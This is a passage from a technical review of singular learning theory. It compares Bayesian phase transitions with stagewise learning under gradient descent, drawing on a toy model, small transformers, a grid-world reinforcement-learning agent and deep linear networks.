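Where exact values are available, the estimates are 6% to 17% too high. A random walk that starts at a high-loss solution can move into a different phase with lower loss, which is how the negative estimates arose. For the estimates in the table, Chen and colleagues tuned the step size by hand and discarded any walk that spent more than 5% of its time below the loss of its starting point.

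### The posterior as samples accumulate

The formula predicts that the 6-gon overtakes the 5-gon when

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75.

The left side is the 6-gon's advantage in fit, and 1.5 is the gap between the two LLCs. The constant 2.75 comes from the standard normal prior over the parameters, which makes the 6-gon's larger weights less probable. The solution is n = 601.

To check this, Chen and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that samples each region of parameter space in proportion to its probability. For every sample size, they generated 10 datasets and collected 3,000 draws for each, from six chains with random starting points. They sorted the draws by the number of corners and the number of positive biases. The 6-gon replaced the 5-gon at a sample size between 600 and 700.

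They also tried smaller versions of the network. With four inputs, the square has zero loss, and it dominated at every sample size, as the theory predicts. With five inputs, the draws showed a transition from square to pentagon. As the formula had also predicted, the 4⁺-gon never dominated in this case, even though its loss is lower than the square's.

This is good evidence for the theory of Bayesian phase transitions, though the predicted crossing at 601 is less certain than it looks. Without the constant, the crossing would be at about 445, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constant terms are not well understood. They assumed that the prior contributes most to them. Their probability model, as printed, also multiplies the squared error by ½, a factor that their loss omits. Including this factor in the free energy would move the crossing to about 1,317, so the prediction agrees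 with the sampling results only if the sampler also omitted it.

The real transition also seems more gradual than the formula implies. At n = 1,000 the formula makes the 6-gon about 1,700 times as probable as the 5-gon, so we would expect roughly two 5-gons among 3,000 draws. But in the run that Chen and colleagues display, all six chains visited other phases, and the 5-gons formed a visible cluster. Chance differences between datasets may explain some of this discrepancy.

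### Gradient descent on a fixed dataset

For the training experiments, Chen and colleagues fixed the dataset at 1,000 examples and ran stochastic gradient descent for 4,500 passes, in batches of 20. They started each run near a square to make it likely to pass through several high-loss solutions. Seven of 30 random seeds produced a run with a transition, and an appendix shows all seven runs. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from posterior draws at n = 100. The plateaus in the loss again lay at the loss values of catalogued solutions.

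Across the experiments they report eight different transitions, in four sequences:

- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻
- 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻
- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4
- 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺

In seven of the eight transitions, the network begins to reconstruct one more input. In the other, from 5 to 5⁺, only the output for the missing input changes. The loss falls and the estimated LLC rises in all eight, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

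On these grounds they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training moves a network from phase α to phase β, there is also some sample size at which β overtakes α in the posterior. The converse need not hold, because a Bayesian transition can lack a counterpart in training if, for instance, a high barrier separates the two phases.

### How well the two axes match

Chen and colleagues looked for antecedents by plotting the free energies of both phases in each transition and checking whether the curves cross. They conclude that six of the eight transitions probably have antecedents. The other two, 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻, are inconclusive because the curves meet at small n, where slight errors in the LLC or the constant can remove the crossing.

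However, these antecedents are calculated, and with six inputs no transition was clearly visible in both sampling and training. The sampler confirmed only the transition from 5 to 6, which never occurred in training. This is understandable, since a run that reaches the 5⁺-gon has no downhill path to the hexagon. The 5⁺-gon is a local minimum, and every small change to it other than a rotation raises the loss.

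The move from 4⁺ to 5 did occur in training. Using an LLC gap of 2, Chen and colleagues calculate its antecedent at about 380 samples, but they warn against relying on the sampled phases below 400. With the LLC estimate of 5.8 for the 4⁺-gon, the gap is about 1.2 and the antecedent moves to roughly 240 samples.

Only the move from 5 to 5⁺ connects two phases with exact LLCs. Their free energies cross near n = 1,600, where the 6-gon is already almost 200 million times as probable as either of them. Chen and colleagues count this as a "local" transition, in which two phases swap ranks while a third has nearly all the probability. At n = 1,000, the size of the training set, the 5-gon is still about 30 times as probable as the 5⁺-gon under the formula, so training moved to the less probable of the two. The analogy holds only if many passes through 1,000 examples act like a single pass through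 more than 1,600.

Chen and colleagues formulated the hypothesis after seeing the staircases, and the theory did not predict which of the 18 families a run would visit. It does constrain the order of the visits. If we ignore the constants and assume that the stages of training follow the order of the Bayesian transitions, each transition must reduce the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the one before. For the sequence from 4⁺⁺⁻ to 5⁺, using exact LLCs where they exist, the reductions per unit are 0.029, 0.029 and 0.005. The first two are indistinguishable given the errors in the estimates, so only the last step gives this prediction real support.

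### The four tests

The posterior's transition passes the derivation test, since it follows from the general argument once one fills in the losses, the LLCs and the prior. The transitions in training don't follow from that argument alone and need the antecedent hypothesis as an extra assumption. In September 2026, Levine still called it a central open question whether the geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

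The exclusion test gives a similar split. A transition at 3,000 samples would have clearly contradicted the Bayesian prediction, but the opposing staircases were a much safer prediction. The 18 catalogued solutions form 153 pairs, and in 151 of them the solution with the lower loss has the higher estimated LLC. Since training mostly lowers the loss, almost any route between plateaus would have produced the same pattern. That relation between loss and LLC is an interesting fact about the landscape, but the rise in LLC is very weak evidence about what determines the path of gradient descent.

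A later paper, *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026), reports that the estimated LLC did fall, by a factor of 3.3, at the main transition in a variant of the toy model. In this variant, some inputs matter more than others and the optimiser is Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent. The result is not a clean counterexample, because it compares the initial weights with step 250, not one plateau with another. Levine notes that the LLC is not defined at saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions, and it is no better defined at an arbitrary starting point. Still, the result shows that an LLC curve can rise or fall depending on where the experimenter starts measuring.

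The posterior alone provides a good deal of information about where training pauses, since the same polygons appear in both. Chen and colleagues attribute this to critical points of the loss, which shape both processes. But the posterior doesn't provide information about timing. A critical sample size can't be used to predict how many steps a plateau lasts, and Lakkapragada's attempt to predict transition times in this model was inconclusive.

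The intervention test is largely untried. Changing the number of inputs from four to five to six altered the posterior as predicted, but Chen and colleagues report training runs only for six. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out that changing the prior can also delay or eliminate a Bayesian transition. In the toy model, halving the prior's standard deviation should delay the 5-to-6 switch from 601 samples to about 1,040, which a sampler could check directly. This dependence on the prior is a difficulty for the hypothesis. Gradient descent uses no prior, so whether a training transition has a Bayesian antecedent can depend on a choice that played no part in the training.

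This may be the most favorable case for the theory, because the network has only 18 parameters, its phases are easy to recognise from a drawing, and some of the LLCs are known exactly. Even so, the sampler failed at 4,000 samples, where most chains got stuck in the phase they started in. Seven of the eight training transitions also involve squares, where the theorem's assumptions fail. Nobody has catalogued a transformer's phases, so researchers have to infer the stages from the training run. The toy model also can't show whether the theory unifies the three phenomena, because it displays only stagewise learning. Its training and test losses fall together, without the delay that defines grokking, and Chen and colleagues did not look for a double-descent peak.

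## Learning stages in transformers and reinforcement-learning agents

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2025) estimated the LLC at many points during a transformer's training. They divided the run into stages wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the network that matched the divisions.

### Two networks and ten stages

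Their language model has two layers, each with eight attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They trained it for 50,000 steps, with 100 new passages of text at each step.

The other network has about 52,000 parameters and does linear regression. Each training sequence contains eight inputs with noisy outputs, and the network has to predict every output from the examples before it. Each sequence has its own four hidden coefficients, so the network can't store them in its weights and has to infer them from the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning.

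Both networks went through their data only once, so the number of samples seen is proportional to the number of steps. This makes the comparison with a Bayesian learner more natural than in Chen and colleagues' training runs, where the sample size stayed at 1,000, but it is still only an analogy.

The table lists the stages of the language model (LM) and the regression network (LR).

| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC | Main change in the network |
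|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common phrases and uses token positions |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Forms the first part of the induction circuit |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Completes the induction circuit |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | None found |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts without using the examples |
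| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns in context |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Same trend, and more weights shrink to zero |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | None found |

Near step 900, the language model's predictions came closest to a simple table of which token tends to follow which. Hoogland and colleagues found that deleting the model's information about token positions had almost no effect on its loss before then, but clearly raised it afterwards. The induction circuit then began to form in stage LM3, when two first-layer heads started to attend to the previous token. Two second-layer heads, the induction heads, completed it in LM4.

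By the end of LR1, the regression network predicted values close to zero for every input. Zero is the best guess for a learner that ignores the examples, because the hidden coefficients average zero. During LR2, the network learned to use the examples. In LR3 and LR4, its error on typical sequences kept falling slightly, but its predictions for very large inputs got worse. Many weights in its final normalization layer, which rescales the network's internal signals, also shrank to zero.

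### Drawing the boundaries

The raw LLC curve is noisy, so Hoogland and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to it and calculated the slope against the logarithm of the training step. They drew a boundary wherever the slope reached zero or came close enough to it. The boundaries depend on the threshold for "close enough", the amount of smoothing, how often the LLC is estimated, and whether the logarithm is used. Once these choices are fixed, a program can find the boundaries without further judgment.

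The stages mostly reappear with other random seeds. LM1 to LM4 occurred in all five runs of the language model, and LM5 split further in three of them. All five runs of the regression network had the same five stages. The evidence that the LLC rises in LR5 is weak, though, because the increase is only 3.6, while repeated estimates with different random noise have an average standard deviation of 4.2.

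The estimator's settings can also move a stage boundary. In theory, the factor nβ in the estimate should be about n / log n. That value would require much longer random walks, so Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with the batch size of 100, which gives 21.7. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues raised the factor to 30 in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) and estimated the LLC on several kinds of text. The fall in the LLC during LM3 flattened out on some of them, and on others it ran from about step 5,500 to step 8,000 instead of from 6,500 to 8,500. They suspect that the new setting, rather than the choice of text, caused these changes.

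A shift of up to 1,000 steps is large for LM3, which lasts only 2,000 steps and has the smallest LLC change in the table. LM1 and LM2, with LLC changes of more than 20, are much better supported.

### Interpretation after the fact

The boundaries did not predict what the network would learn. Hoogland and colleagues write that they "search for concomitant changes" after identifying the stages, and many of their measurements come from earlier work at Anthropic that had already found the induction circuit in this type of network. With enough measurements, some would change during almost any stage. A fairer test would be to check whether the changes line up better with the LLC boundaries than with randomly placed ones.

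The matches vary in quality. The match at the end of LM1 is sharp, with three separate measurements turning at the same step. By contrast, the attention of the previous-token heads rises through both LM3 and LM4. The heads of the future induction circuit start to share information near the beginning of LM2, thousands of steps before the circuit has any measurable effect. In the regression network, some normalization weights begin to shrink halfway through LR2.

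A one-layer version of the language model reaches the same three turning points, also at step 900, but its estimated LLC falls between steps 400 and 900, whereas the two-layer model's LLC rises throughout LM1. Hoogland and colleagues did not look closely into the reason. This is a weakness on the exclusion test, because the same piece of learning can end with the LLC going up in one network and down in another.

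The method is still useful in practice because it can detect a change before anyone knows what to measure. In LM3 the loss falls by only 0.18, and few people would have guessed from the loss curve that a circuit was starting to form.

The paper's first version, in 2024, was titled *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. In the second version's title, degeneracy "drives" stagewise development. The journal version replaced "drives" with "and", removing the causal claim from the title. The text changed less, as it was already more cautious than "drives". The journal version describes the evidence as "suggestive" and leaves a causal connection to future work. An appendix explains that establishing one would require progress in relating gradient descent to Bayesian learning.

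### When the coefficient falls

The loss and the LLC both fall during LM3, LR3 and LR4. If we apply the free-energy formula to these networks and ignore the constant terms, the network at the end of LM3 is more probable than the one at the end of LM2 at every sample size, because its loss and LLC are both lower. The posterior would therefore never concentrate around the network at the end of LM2. For the same reason, it would never concentrate around the networks at the ends of LR2 and LR3.

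Constant terms could change this, for example if the prior strongly favored the earlier state, but their size is unknown for these networks. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that an idealized posterior should not concentrate on the more complex of two equally good solutions, and they call a full account of these stages an open problem.

As in the toy model, the theory predicts that each stage with a rising LLC should reduce the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the previous such stage. In the language model, the reductions per unit are 0.088 for LM1, 0.054 for LM2, 0.046 for LM4 and 0.19 for LM5. LM5 is out of order, but its LLC change is small and the estimates are noisiest late in training. An error that scaled all the LLC estimates equally would not affect the order. In the regression network, the reductions per unit are 0.015 for both LR1 and LR2, and 0.008 for LR5. Most of these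 results agree with the theory. However, gradient descent also tends to learn first whatever reduces the loss fastest, so we might see a similar order without any Bayesian trade-off.

Hoogland and colleagues think the shrinking weights explain part of the fall in λ in the regression network. As in Levine's example of a column of zeros, weights that read from an unused dimension no longer matter. With 64 such weights, λ would drop by 32, compared with a total fall of about 56 over LR3 and LR4. This argument holds only if the unused signals are exactly zero, but in the real network they are only small. The weights shrank even though the researchers did not penalise large weights, so the tendency must come from the optimiser or the architecture.

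Cullen and colleagues also see this Type B pattern, a falling LLC with nearly constant loss, in grokking. In grokking the network with the lower LLC generalizes better, but here the network gets worse on large inputs as its LLC falls. Both changes may be simplifications in the same geometric sense, but we can't tell from a falling LLC alone whether a network will do better on unfamiliar data.

### Would any measure of complexity do?

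A skeptic might say that when a network learns in steps, any reasonable measure of its complexity will rise in steps. Some evidence supports this. Wang and colleagues point out that in many small networks the rank of the weights, roughly the number of independent directions they use, rises in steps as the loss falls. Hoogland and colleagues cite work by Angelica Chen and others in which two complexity measures spike when a language model acquires a syntactic structure.

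The best answer comes from comparing the local learning coefficient (LLC) with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves. In the regression network, these statistics don't show three of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000 the curvature decreases while the LLC is still rising, and from about step 120,000 the curvature increases while the LLC is falling.

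Judging the Hessian only by boundaries that came from the LLC would be circular. But two of the four boundaries, at the ends of LR1 and LR2, are also clearly visible in the loss. The Hessian statistics therefore miss at least one boundary that we could have found without the LLC.

The difference is smaller in the language model. Wang and colleagues found that the Hessian trace shows the boundaries at the ends of LM1 and LM3 but not the one at the end of LM2. After LM4 the trace keeps rising, while the LLC nearly levels off. They also tried to estimate the Hessian's rank, which is more closely related to the LLC in theory because λ is at least half the rank. The estimates depended so much on the settings that they considered the result inconclusive.

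The LLC captures information that curvature does not, and in the regression network it accounts for the stages clearly better. This supports using the LLC as a measure, but it might still only track the changes without causing them.

### Attention heads and computer code

Wang and colleagues made the measurement more specific, calling the results refined LLCs. They estimated the LLC of a single attention head by letting the random walk change only that head's weights. They also estimated LLCs using other data, such as computer code, in place of the training text.

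They did this for all 16 heads of the two-layer language model and used a standard algorithm to group the heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training. They had separately determined the heads' functions, and the groups matched these functions. For example, induction heads were in one group, and heads that memorize common token sequences were in others. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more sequences tended to have higher LLCs.

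This work does better on the exclusion test. Wang and colleagues predicted that induction heads would have a higher LLC on code than on ordinary text, because code contains many repeated names and symbols, and that heads that memorize phrases rare in code would have a lower one. Both predictions were correct. The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC than the other on code, so the researchers also predicted that this head had specialized in code-like patterns. When they disabled it, the model's predictions that worsened most did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

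These results test whether the LLC measures how much a head has learned about a given kind of data, and any of them could have gone the other way. They don't involve the trade-off between loss and λ log n, so they can't show that this trade-off determines when a network learns something.

The refined LLCs also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described before. Around LM3, some first-layer heads seemed to stop memorizing simple phrases and start supporting heads in the second layer. To check this, they took a second-layer head that matches brackets and replaced the signals it received from those first-layer heads with average values. This began to increase the loss on nested brackets at about the time they expected, while the effect on simple brackets was small by the end of training.

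This intervention changes the circuit rather than λ. It confirms that the LLC pointed to something the network uses, but it doesn't show whether a change in degeneracy made the circuit form.

### Which examples matter, and when

Lee and colleagues derived a different kind of prediction, about the influence of one training example on another. Influence here means how much the expected loss on example j changes if example i gets slightly more weight. For a Bayesian learner, it equals minus the covariance of the two losses over the posterior. If two phases U and V share the posterior, with probabilities π_U and π_V, then

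covariance = average covariance within the phases + π_U π_V × (gap in mean loss on i) × (gap in mean loss on j),

where each gap is the mean loss in U minus the mean loss in V.

The last term is largest when the phases are equally probable. If each example's mean loss is 2 lower in the new phase, the term is 1 when the phases are equally probable but only 0.04 when one phase has probability 0.99. If one loss falls and the other rises, the term is negative. Influence can therefore peak during a transition and change sign.

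Lee and colleagues tested this on a small network that learns to describe plants and animals. It first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early in training, the dog example helps the network learn about sparrows because both are animals, but later it makes this harder because the network has to distinguish mammals from birds. The influence peaks when the network begins to learn a new distinction. Retraining without the dog example gave a similar influence curve, and removing examples for a short period had the largest effect when their measured influence peaked.

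In Pythia, a family of public language models, the influence between tokens in repeated patterns starts to grow around training step 128 and peaks near step 30,000. This agrees with earlier findings about when these models form their induction circuits. Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model with extra weight on repeated patterns. The extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads much more when they applied it as the circuit began to form than when they applied it earlier.

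These predictions are sharper on the exclusion test than the prediction that the LLC will rise, because a peak has to occur at a particular time and for particular examples. But the derivation requires only that two phases share the posterior. It does not contain λ, so any theory with abrupt switches between phases would predict the same peaks.

Of these studies, the extra-weight experiment comes closest to intervening on the timing of a stage. It partly supports the free-energy formula, because more weight on repeated patterns makes the induction circuit more valuable, which should bring the transition forward. The importance of timing is harder to reconcile with the formula, because a Bayesian posterior depends on which data the learner has seen, not on their order. If two runs had received the same extra weight by a given step, a Bayesian learner would be in the same state in both. The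 smaller benefit of earlier weighting therefore looks like an effect of gradient descent that the Bayesian picture leaves out.

### A mouse, some cheese and a prediction made in advance

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, first posted in January 2026, extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable expected reward and the agent's own, and proves a version of the free-energy formula for a Bayesian-style posterior over policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The proof needs an extra condition, which holds, for example, if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. This is good evidence on the derivation test, because the same argument covers a new kind of learning with one added condition. As with transformers, the step from the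 posterior to gradient descent remains an assumption.

They predicted from the formula that the regret would fall in sudden drops between plateaus, and that the LLC would rise at each drop. They tested this with a simulated mouse in an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is smaller the longer the mouse takes. The cheese is in the top-left corner in some episodes and can be anywhere in the others.

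The agents typically passed through three phases. At first they moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then they headed for the top-left corner by a shortest path, going through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally they went straight to the cheese. Across 25 training runs, the average LLC was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

The study avoids two weaknesses of the transformer experiments. The prediction came from the theory, and the researchers identified the phases from the agent's behavior instead of from the LLC curve, so the phases provide an independent check on the LLC. Still, the prediction wasn't especially risky. Researchers had seen plateaus in reinforcement learning before, and by almost any standard, a policy that ignores the cheese is simpler than one that finds it. In every run, the LLC drifted down late in the third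 phase while the policy hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to gradient descent finding simpler ways to represent the same policy.

They also varied the discount factor, which sets how quickly the reward shrinks with delay. With a higher factor, the mouse loses less reward by wandering, so the regret gap between the first two phases should be smaller. According to the free-energy formula, the switch should then come later. In the experiments, agents with a higher discount factor did take longer to reach the second phase, and with some settings they went directly to the third.

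This intervention is better than most because it changes the performance gap while keeping the policies that define the phases the same. But a smaller difference in reward also gives gradient descent a weaker signal, so we would expect a delay with or without the theory. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether the number of episodes before the switch grows in line with the LLC gap divided by the regret gap, as the formula requires.

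## Deep linear networks, and the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent

In a deep linear network, researchers can calculate the timing of each stage directly from the training equations, without using a posterior. Such a network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no ReLU or other nonlinearity. A single matrix could compute the same functions, but splitting it into factors makes the training equations nonlinear.

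### One equation for each mode

The smallest example, with which *The Thalweg and the Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Networks without Hessians* (2026) begins, has only two weights, v and w, and multiplies its input by both. Suppose the correct multiplier is s and the inputs have variance 1, so the loss is ½(s − vw)². Every pair with vw = s is perfect. The point v = w = 0 is a saddle: the gradient is zero there, but the loss falls if both weights grow with the same sign. Gradient descent with very small steps follows

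dv/dt = w(s − vw) and dw/dt = v(s − vw).

If the weights start out equal, their product a = vw obeys

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

While a is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s. It levels off as it approaches s, which gives a sigmoid curve.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed that the training of a larger linear network can split into independent copies of this equation. Each copy corresponds to one mode, an input-output pattern whose strength is a singular value s of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. According to Levine, this split requires that the inputs be uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the initial weights line up with the modes, and that the two layers start in balance, as v and w did above.

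For example, if two modes have s = 3 and s = 1, and each weight along them starts at 0.001, both products start at one millionth.

| Time | Strong mode (target 3) | Weak mode (target 1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 10.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.0001 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 0.0002 |

The error stays near 10, drops to about 1, stays there for a while and then drops to zero. The network has learned half of the strong mode at time 2.5 and half of the weak one at 6.9. If both products start at 0.001 instead, these times fall to 1.3 and 3.5. The network learns the strong mode first only if the two starting values are comparable. If the strong mode starts at 10⁻⁸ and the weak one at 0.01, the network has learned half of the weak one at time 2.3 and half of the strong one at 3.3.

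The staircase also appears under less restrictive conditions. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with small initial weights typically learn the singular values one by one, from largest to smallest. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) that the noise of stochastic gradient descent doesn't fundamentally change this. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025) extends the mechanism to ReLU networks, convolutional networks and a simple form of attention. On a plateau, these networks are near a saddle, where a network with fewer units could compute the same function.

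The plateaus occur because gradient descent spends time near a saddle, and the singular values and starting weights determine how long they last. This explanation doesn't use a prior, a sample size or a learning coefficient.

### What the learning coefficient would add

Mathematicians know λ exactly for linear networks. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) includes a formula for it. For a network with 10 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, the formula gives λ = 9.5 if the correct function has no modes, 14 if it has one and 18 if it has two. A regular model with the same 40 weights would have λ = 20. So after learning two modes from n training examples, a Bayesian learner should have an expected error of about 18/n. The training equations don't give this figure, because they leave out the error that comes from learning from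 limited, noisy data.

A Bayesian learner also learns the strong mode first, but the relative timing differs from gradient descent. If the noise in the outputs has variance 1, leaving out a mode of strength s raises the loss by ½s² per sample, so the number of samples needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/s². Detecting the weak mode in the example therefore takes about nine times as many samples as detecting the strong one, whereas gradient descent took only 2.8 times as long to learn it.

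Murfet told AXRP that the Bayesian story of rising complexity is "exactly what's happening in the deep linear networks". This is a fair description of the order in which the networks learn the modes. Changing the number of inputs and outputs should separate the Bayesian account from the gradient descent one. With 100 of each instead of 10, the gap in λ between one mode and two grows from 4 to 49, so a Bayesian learner would need much more data before it adopted the weak mode. The training equation for that mode contains only s and the starting value, so gradient descent on the exact loss would take just as long to learn it as before.

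### Opposing staircases

In September 2026, Levine turned the "opposing staircases" of Chen and colleagues into an open problem about deep linear networks. The problem is to prove or refute that a geometric measure of complexity rises each time the loss falls, as gradient descent passes from one saddle to the next. Solving it first requires finding the right measure.

The LLC as usually defined doesn't apply at a saddle. The definition, given in *Patterning* (2026), requires a neighborhood of w\* where no parameter has a lower loss than w\*, but every neighborhood of a saddle contains parameters with lower loss. The parameters whose loss is at most ε above the saddle's therefore include a region of lower loss, and the volume of that region doesn't shrink to zero as ε does.

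Levine suggests a two-sided exponent as one candidate. It measures how fast the set of nearby parameters with loss within ε of the saddle's, above or below, loses volume as ε shrinks. This exponent is at most 1 at every saddle, however many modes the network has learned, so it can't rise in a staircase. Around any saddle, some parameters have higher loss and others lower, so a surface where the loss equals the saddle's runs between them. This surface has only one dimension fewer than the parameter space. The parameters within ε of the saddle's loss include a layer around the surface, and the volume of that layer shrinks no faster than ε. In the 10-2-10 network, the exponent would stay at or below 1 until the last step and then jump to 18.

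We could instead assign each plateau the λ of a network whose target contains only the modes learned so far. These values do increase, from 9.5 to 14 to 18. But this replaces the actual target with a different one at each plateau, and counting the learned modes also gives an increasing sequence and is much easier.

In practice, researchers estimate a number anyway. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats every point in training as a "local Bayesian model", with a Gaussian prior that keeps the sampled parameters close to that point. This always yields an estimate, but the estimate depends on the strength of the prior as well as on the geometry.

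Levine proposes running the standard LLC estimator along a simulated staircase as a first check. Murfet said in the 2024 interview that the estimate jumps at the transitions in deep linear networks, and *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* lists these networks among the easiest places to confirm predicted transitions. The jumps show that the estimator responds to each new mode, but not what it is estimating at a saddle.

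### Two kinds of learning

Deep linear networks are unusual because both Bayesian learning and gradient descent have exact solutions for them. In general, the setting of Watanabe's theorems differs from a training run in several ways at once.

| | Bayesian theorems | A training run |
|---|---|---|
| What increases | Number of samples | Number of steps |
| Loss whose geometry matters | Average over all possible data | Average over the training set |
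| Starting point | A prior over all parameters | One set of random weights |
| Result | A distribution over parameters | One set of weights |

Training on each example only once, as in the transformer experiments, removes only the first of these differences. Grokking experiments use fixed training sets, so all of the differences remain.

Murfet told AXRP that connecting the Bayesian theory to gradient descent would require the final weights from many training runs to be distributed roughly like the posterior, so that their average test error resembled a quantity in the theory. Murfet didn't know whether they were distributed this way and didn't expect anyone to settle the question soon. In 2026, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, a paper from within the research programme, still described the theory as "conjecturally related" to stages in ordinary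 training.

### Noisy gradient descent as sampling

The most common argument for connecting gradient descent to Bayesian learning is that gradient descent with the right kind of noise samples from the posterior. Suppose we train a network on the full dataset with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, and add independent Gaussian noise at each step. If the steps are small enough and training runs long enough, the fraction of time spent in each region of weight space matches that region's posterior probability. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives the exact correspondence. Stronger weight decay gives a narrower prior, and the amount of added noise sets a temperature T, which corresponds to noise of variance T/2 in the data.

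In ordinary training, the noise comes from the random choice of examples in each batch. Cullen and colleagues treat this as approximately the same process, with a temperature that rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. They assume that batches are much smaller than the dataset and that the noise changes slowly across parameter space. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) notes that actual batch noise is more structured than independent Gaussian noise.

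This argument suggests a way to get a Bayesian phase transition from a fixed dataset. In the posterior, lowering the temperature has the same effect as adding samples, since both give differences in loss more weight. Reducing the learning rate during training might therefore move a network from a simple phase to a more accurate one. However, this works only if the network has time to reach equilibrium at each temperature, and even the sampler in the 18-parameter toy model got stuck at 4,000 samples.

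The sampling argument also fits stagewise learning poorly, because it describes where noisy training ends up after a long time, and the stages happen before then. The two-mode staircase above occurs without any noise. Corlouer and colleagues found that in deep linear networks, the long-run distribution of each mode approximates a sampler's only if the labels are noisy. Without label noise, it matches the result of noiseless training.

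### A slow drift toward degenerate solutions

In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) analyzes how a model's parameters move under noisy training after they reach zero training loss. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent in continuous time with equal, independent noise in every direction. Larsson keeps the dataset fixed and studies the dynamics as the learning rate becomes very small.

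The loss x⁴y² is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, the x-axis has λ = 1/2 because the loss rises like y² around it, and the y-axis has λ = 1/4 because the loss rises like x⁴ around it. If training starts on the x-axis at x = 1, noise keeps pushing it off the axis and the gradient keeps pushing it back. The valley around the axis widens toward the origin and is four times as wide at x = 1/2 as at x = 1. Because of this widening, the noise and gradient together produce an average drift of −2/x, toward the origin. Once training reaches the origin, it moves onto the y-axis and stays there, so λ falls from 1/2 to 1/4 with no change in the loss.

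The drift is slow. If the gradient noise has variance 2 in each direction, reaching the origin from x = 1 takes 0.5/η² steps on average, where η is the learning rate. This is about 5,000 steps at η = 0.01 and 500,000 at η = 0.001. Reaching the bottom of a valley usually takes a number of steps proportional to only 1/η, so there can be a long delay between fitting the data and finding the more degenerate solution.

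Larsson's general result covers any loss that is a real-analytic function of the parameters. It groups the perfect solutions by λ and multiplicity. The calculated motion goes from less degenerate groups to more degenerate ones, as far as a path of perfect solutions allows. This is the Type B pattern, in which λ falls at constant loss, and it requires no increase in n. The result makes the bridge considerably more plausible for this pattern, but it doesn't apply to Type A stages, where the loss falls and λ rises.

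Even for Type B, Larsson only derives the likely limiting motion and doesn't prove that the noisy process converges to it. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption of equal noise in every direction. If a network with squared-error loss fits every example exactly, the gradient for each example is zero, so the batch noise vanishes along the valley floor and the drift stops unless there is another source of noise. In addition, λ here describes the training loss, whereas Watanabe's theorem links generalization to λ for the average loss over all possible data. On a small dataset, a solution that merely memorizes could be very degenerate as measured by λ for the training loss. Larsson leaves the connection between the two versions of λ as an open problem.

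### Bounds that hold for any training method

In November 2026, Muta and Imaizumi asked instead whether a low LLC is useful regardless of how training found the solution. They first proved that λ is at least half the rank of the Hessian at any local minimum of the expected loss. This rank is the number of directions in which the loss curves, and some researchers use it as a measure of effective dimension. Their second result bounds the covering number, which is the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover all the loss functions that parameters near a solution can produce. For τ above some threshold ρ, this number is at most (1 + 2K/(τ − ρ))^(2λ), where K is a constant. The total number of parameters doesn't appear in the exponent.

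From this they derived a bound on the expected loss of a trained network near a perfect solution:

expected loss ≤ training loss + 96 √(2λKB/n) + two small error terms,

where B is the largest possible loss. It holds with high probability, and the learner need not be Bayesian. The assumptions are that some parameter setting predicts as well as any function could, that the loss is analytic, that the gradients at perfect solutions vary no more than a constant times the curvature, and that training ended within a small distance of such a solution. One of the error terms depends on that distance and doesn't shrink with more data. ReLU networks violate the analyticity assumption, and experiments with them didn't clearly support the rank bound.

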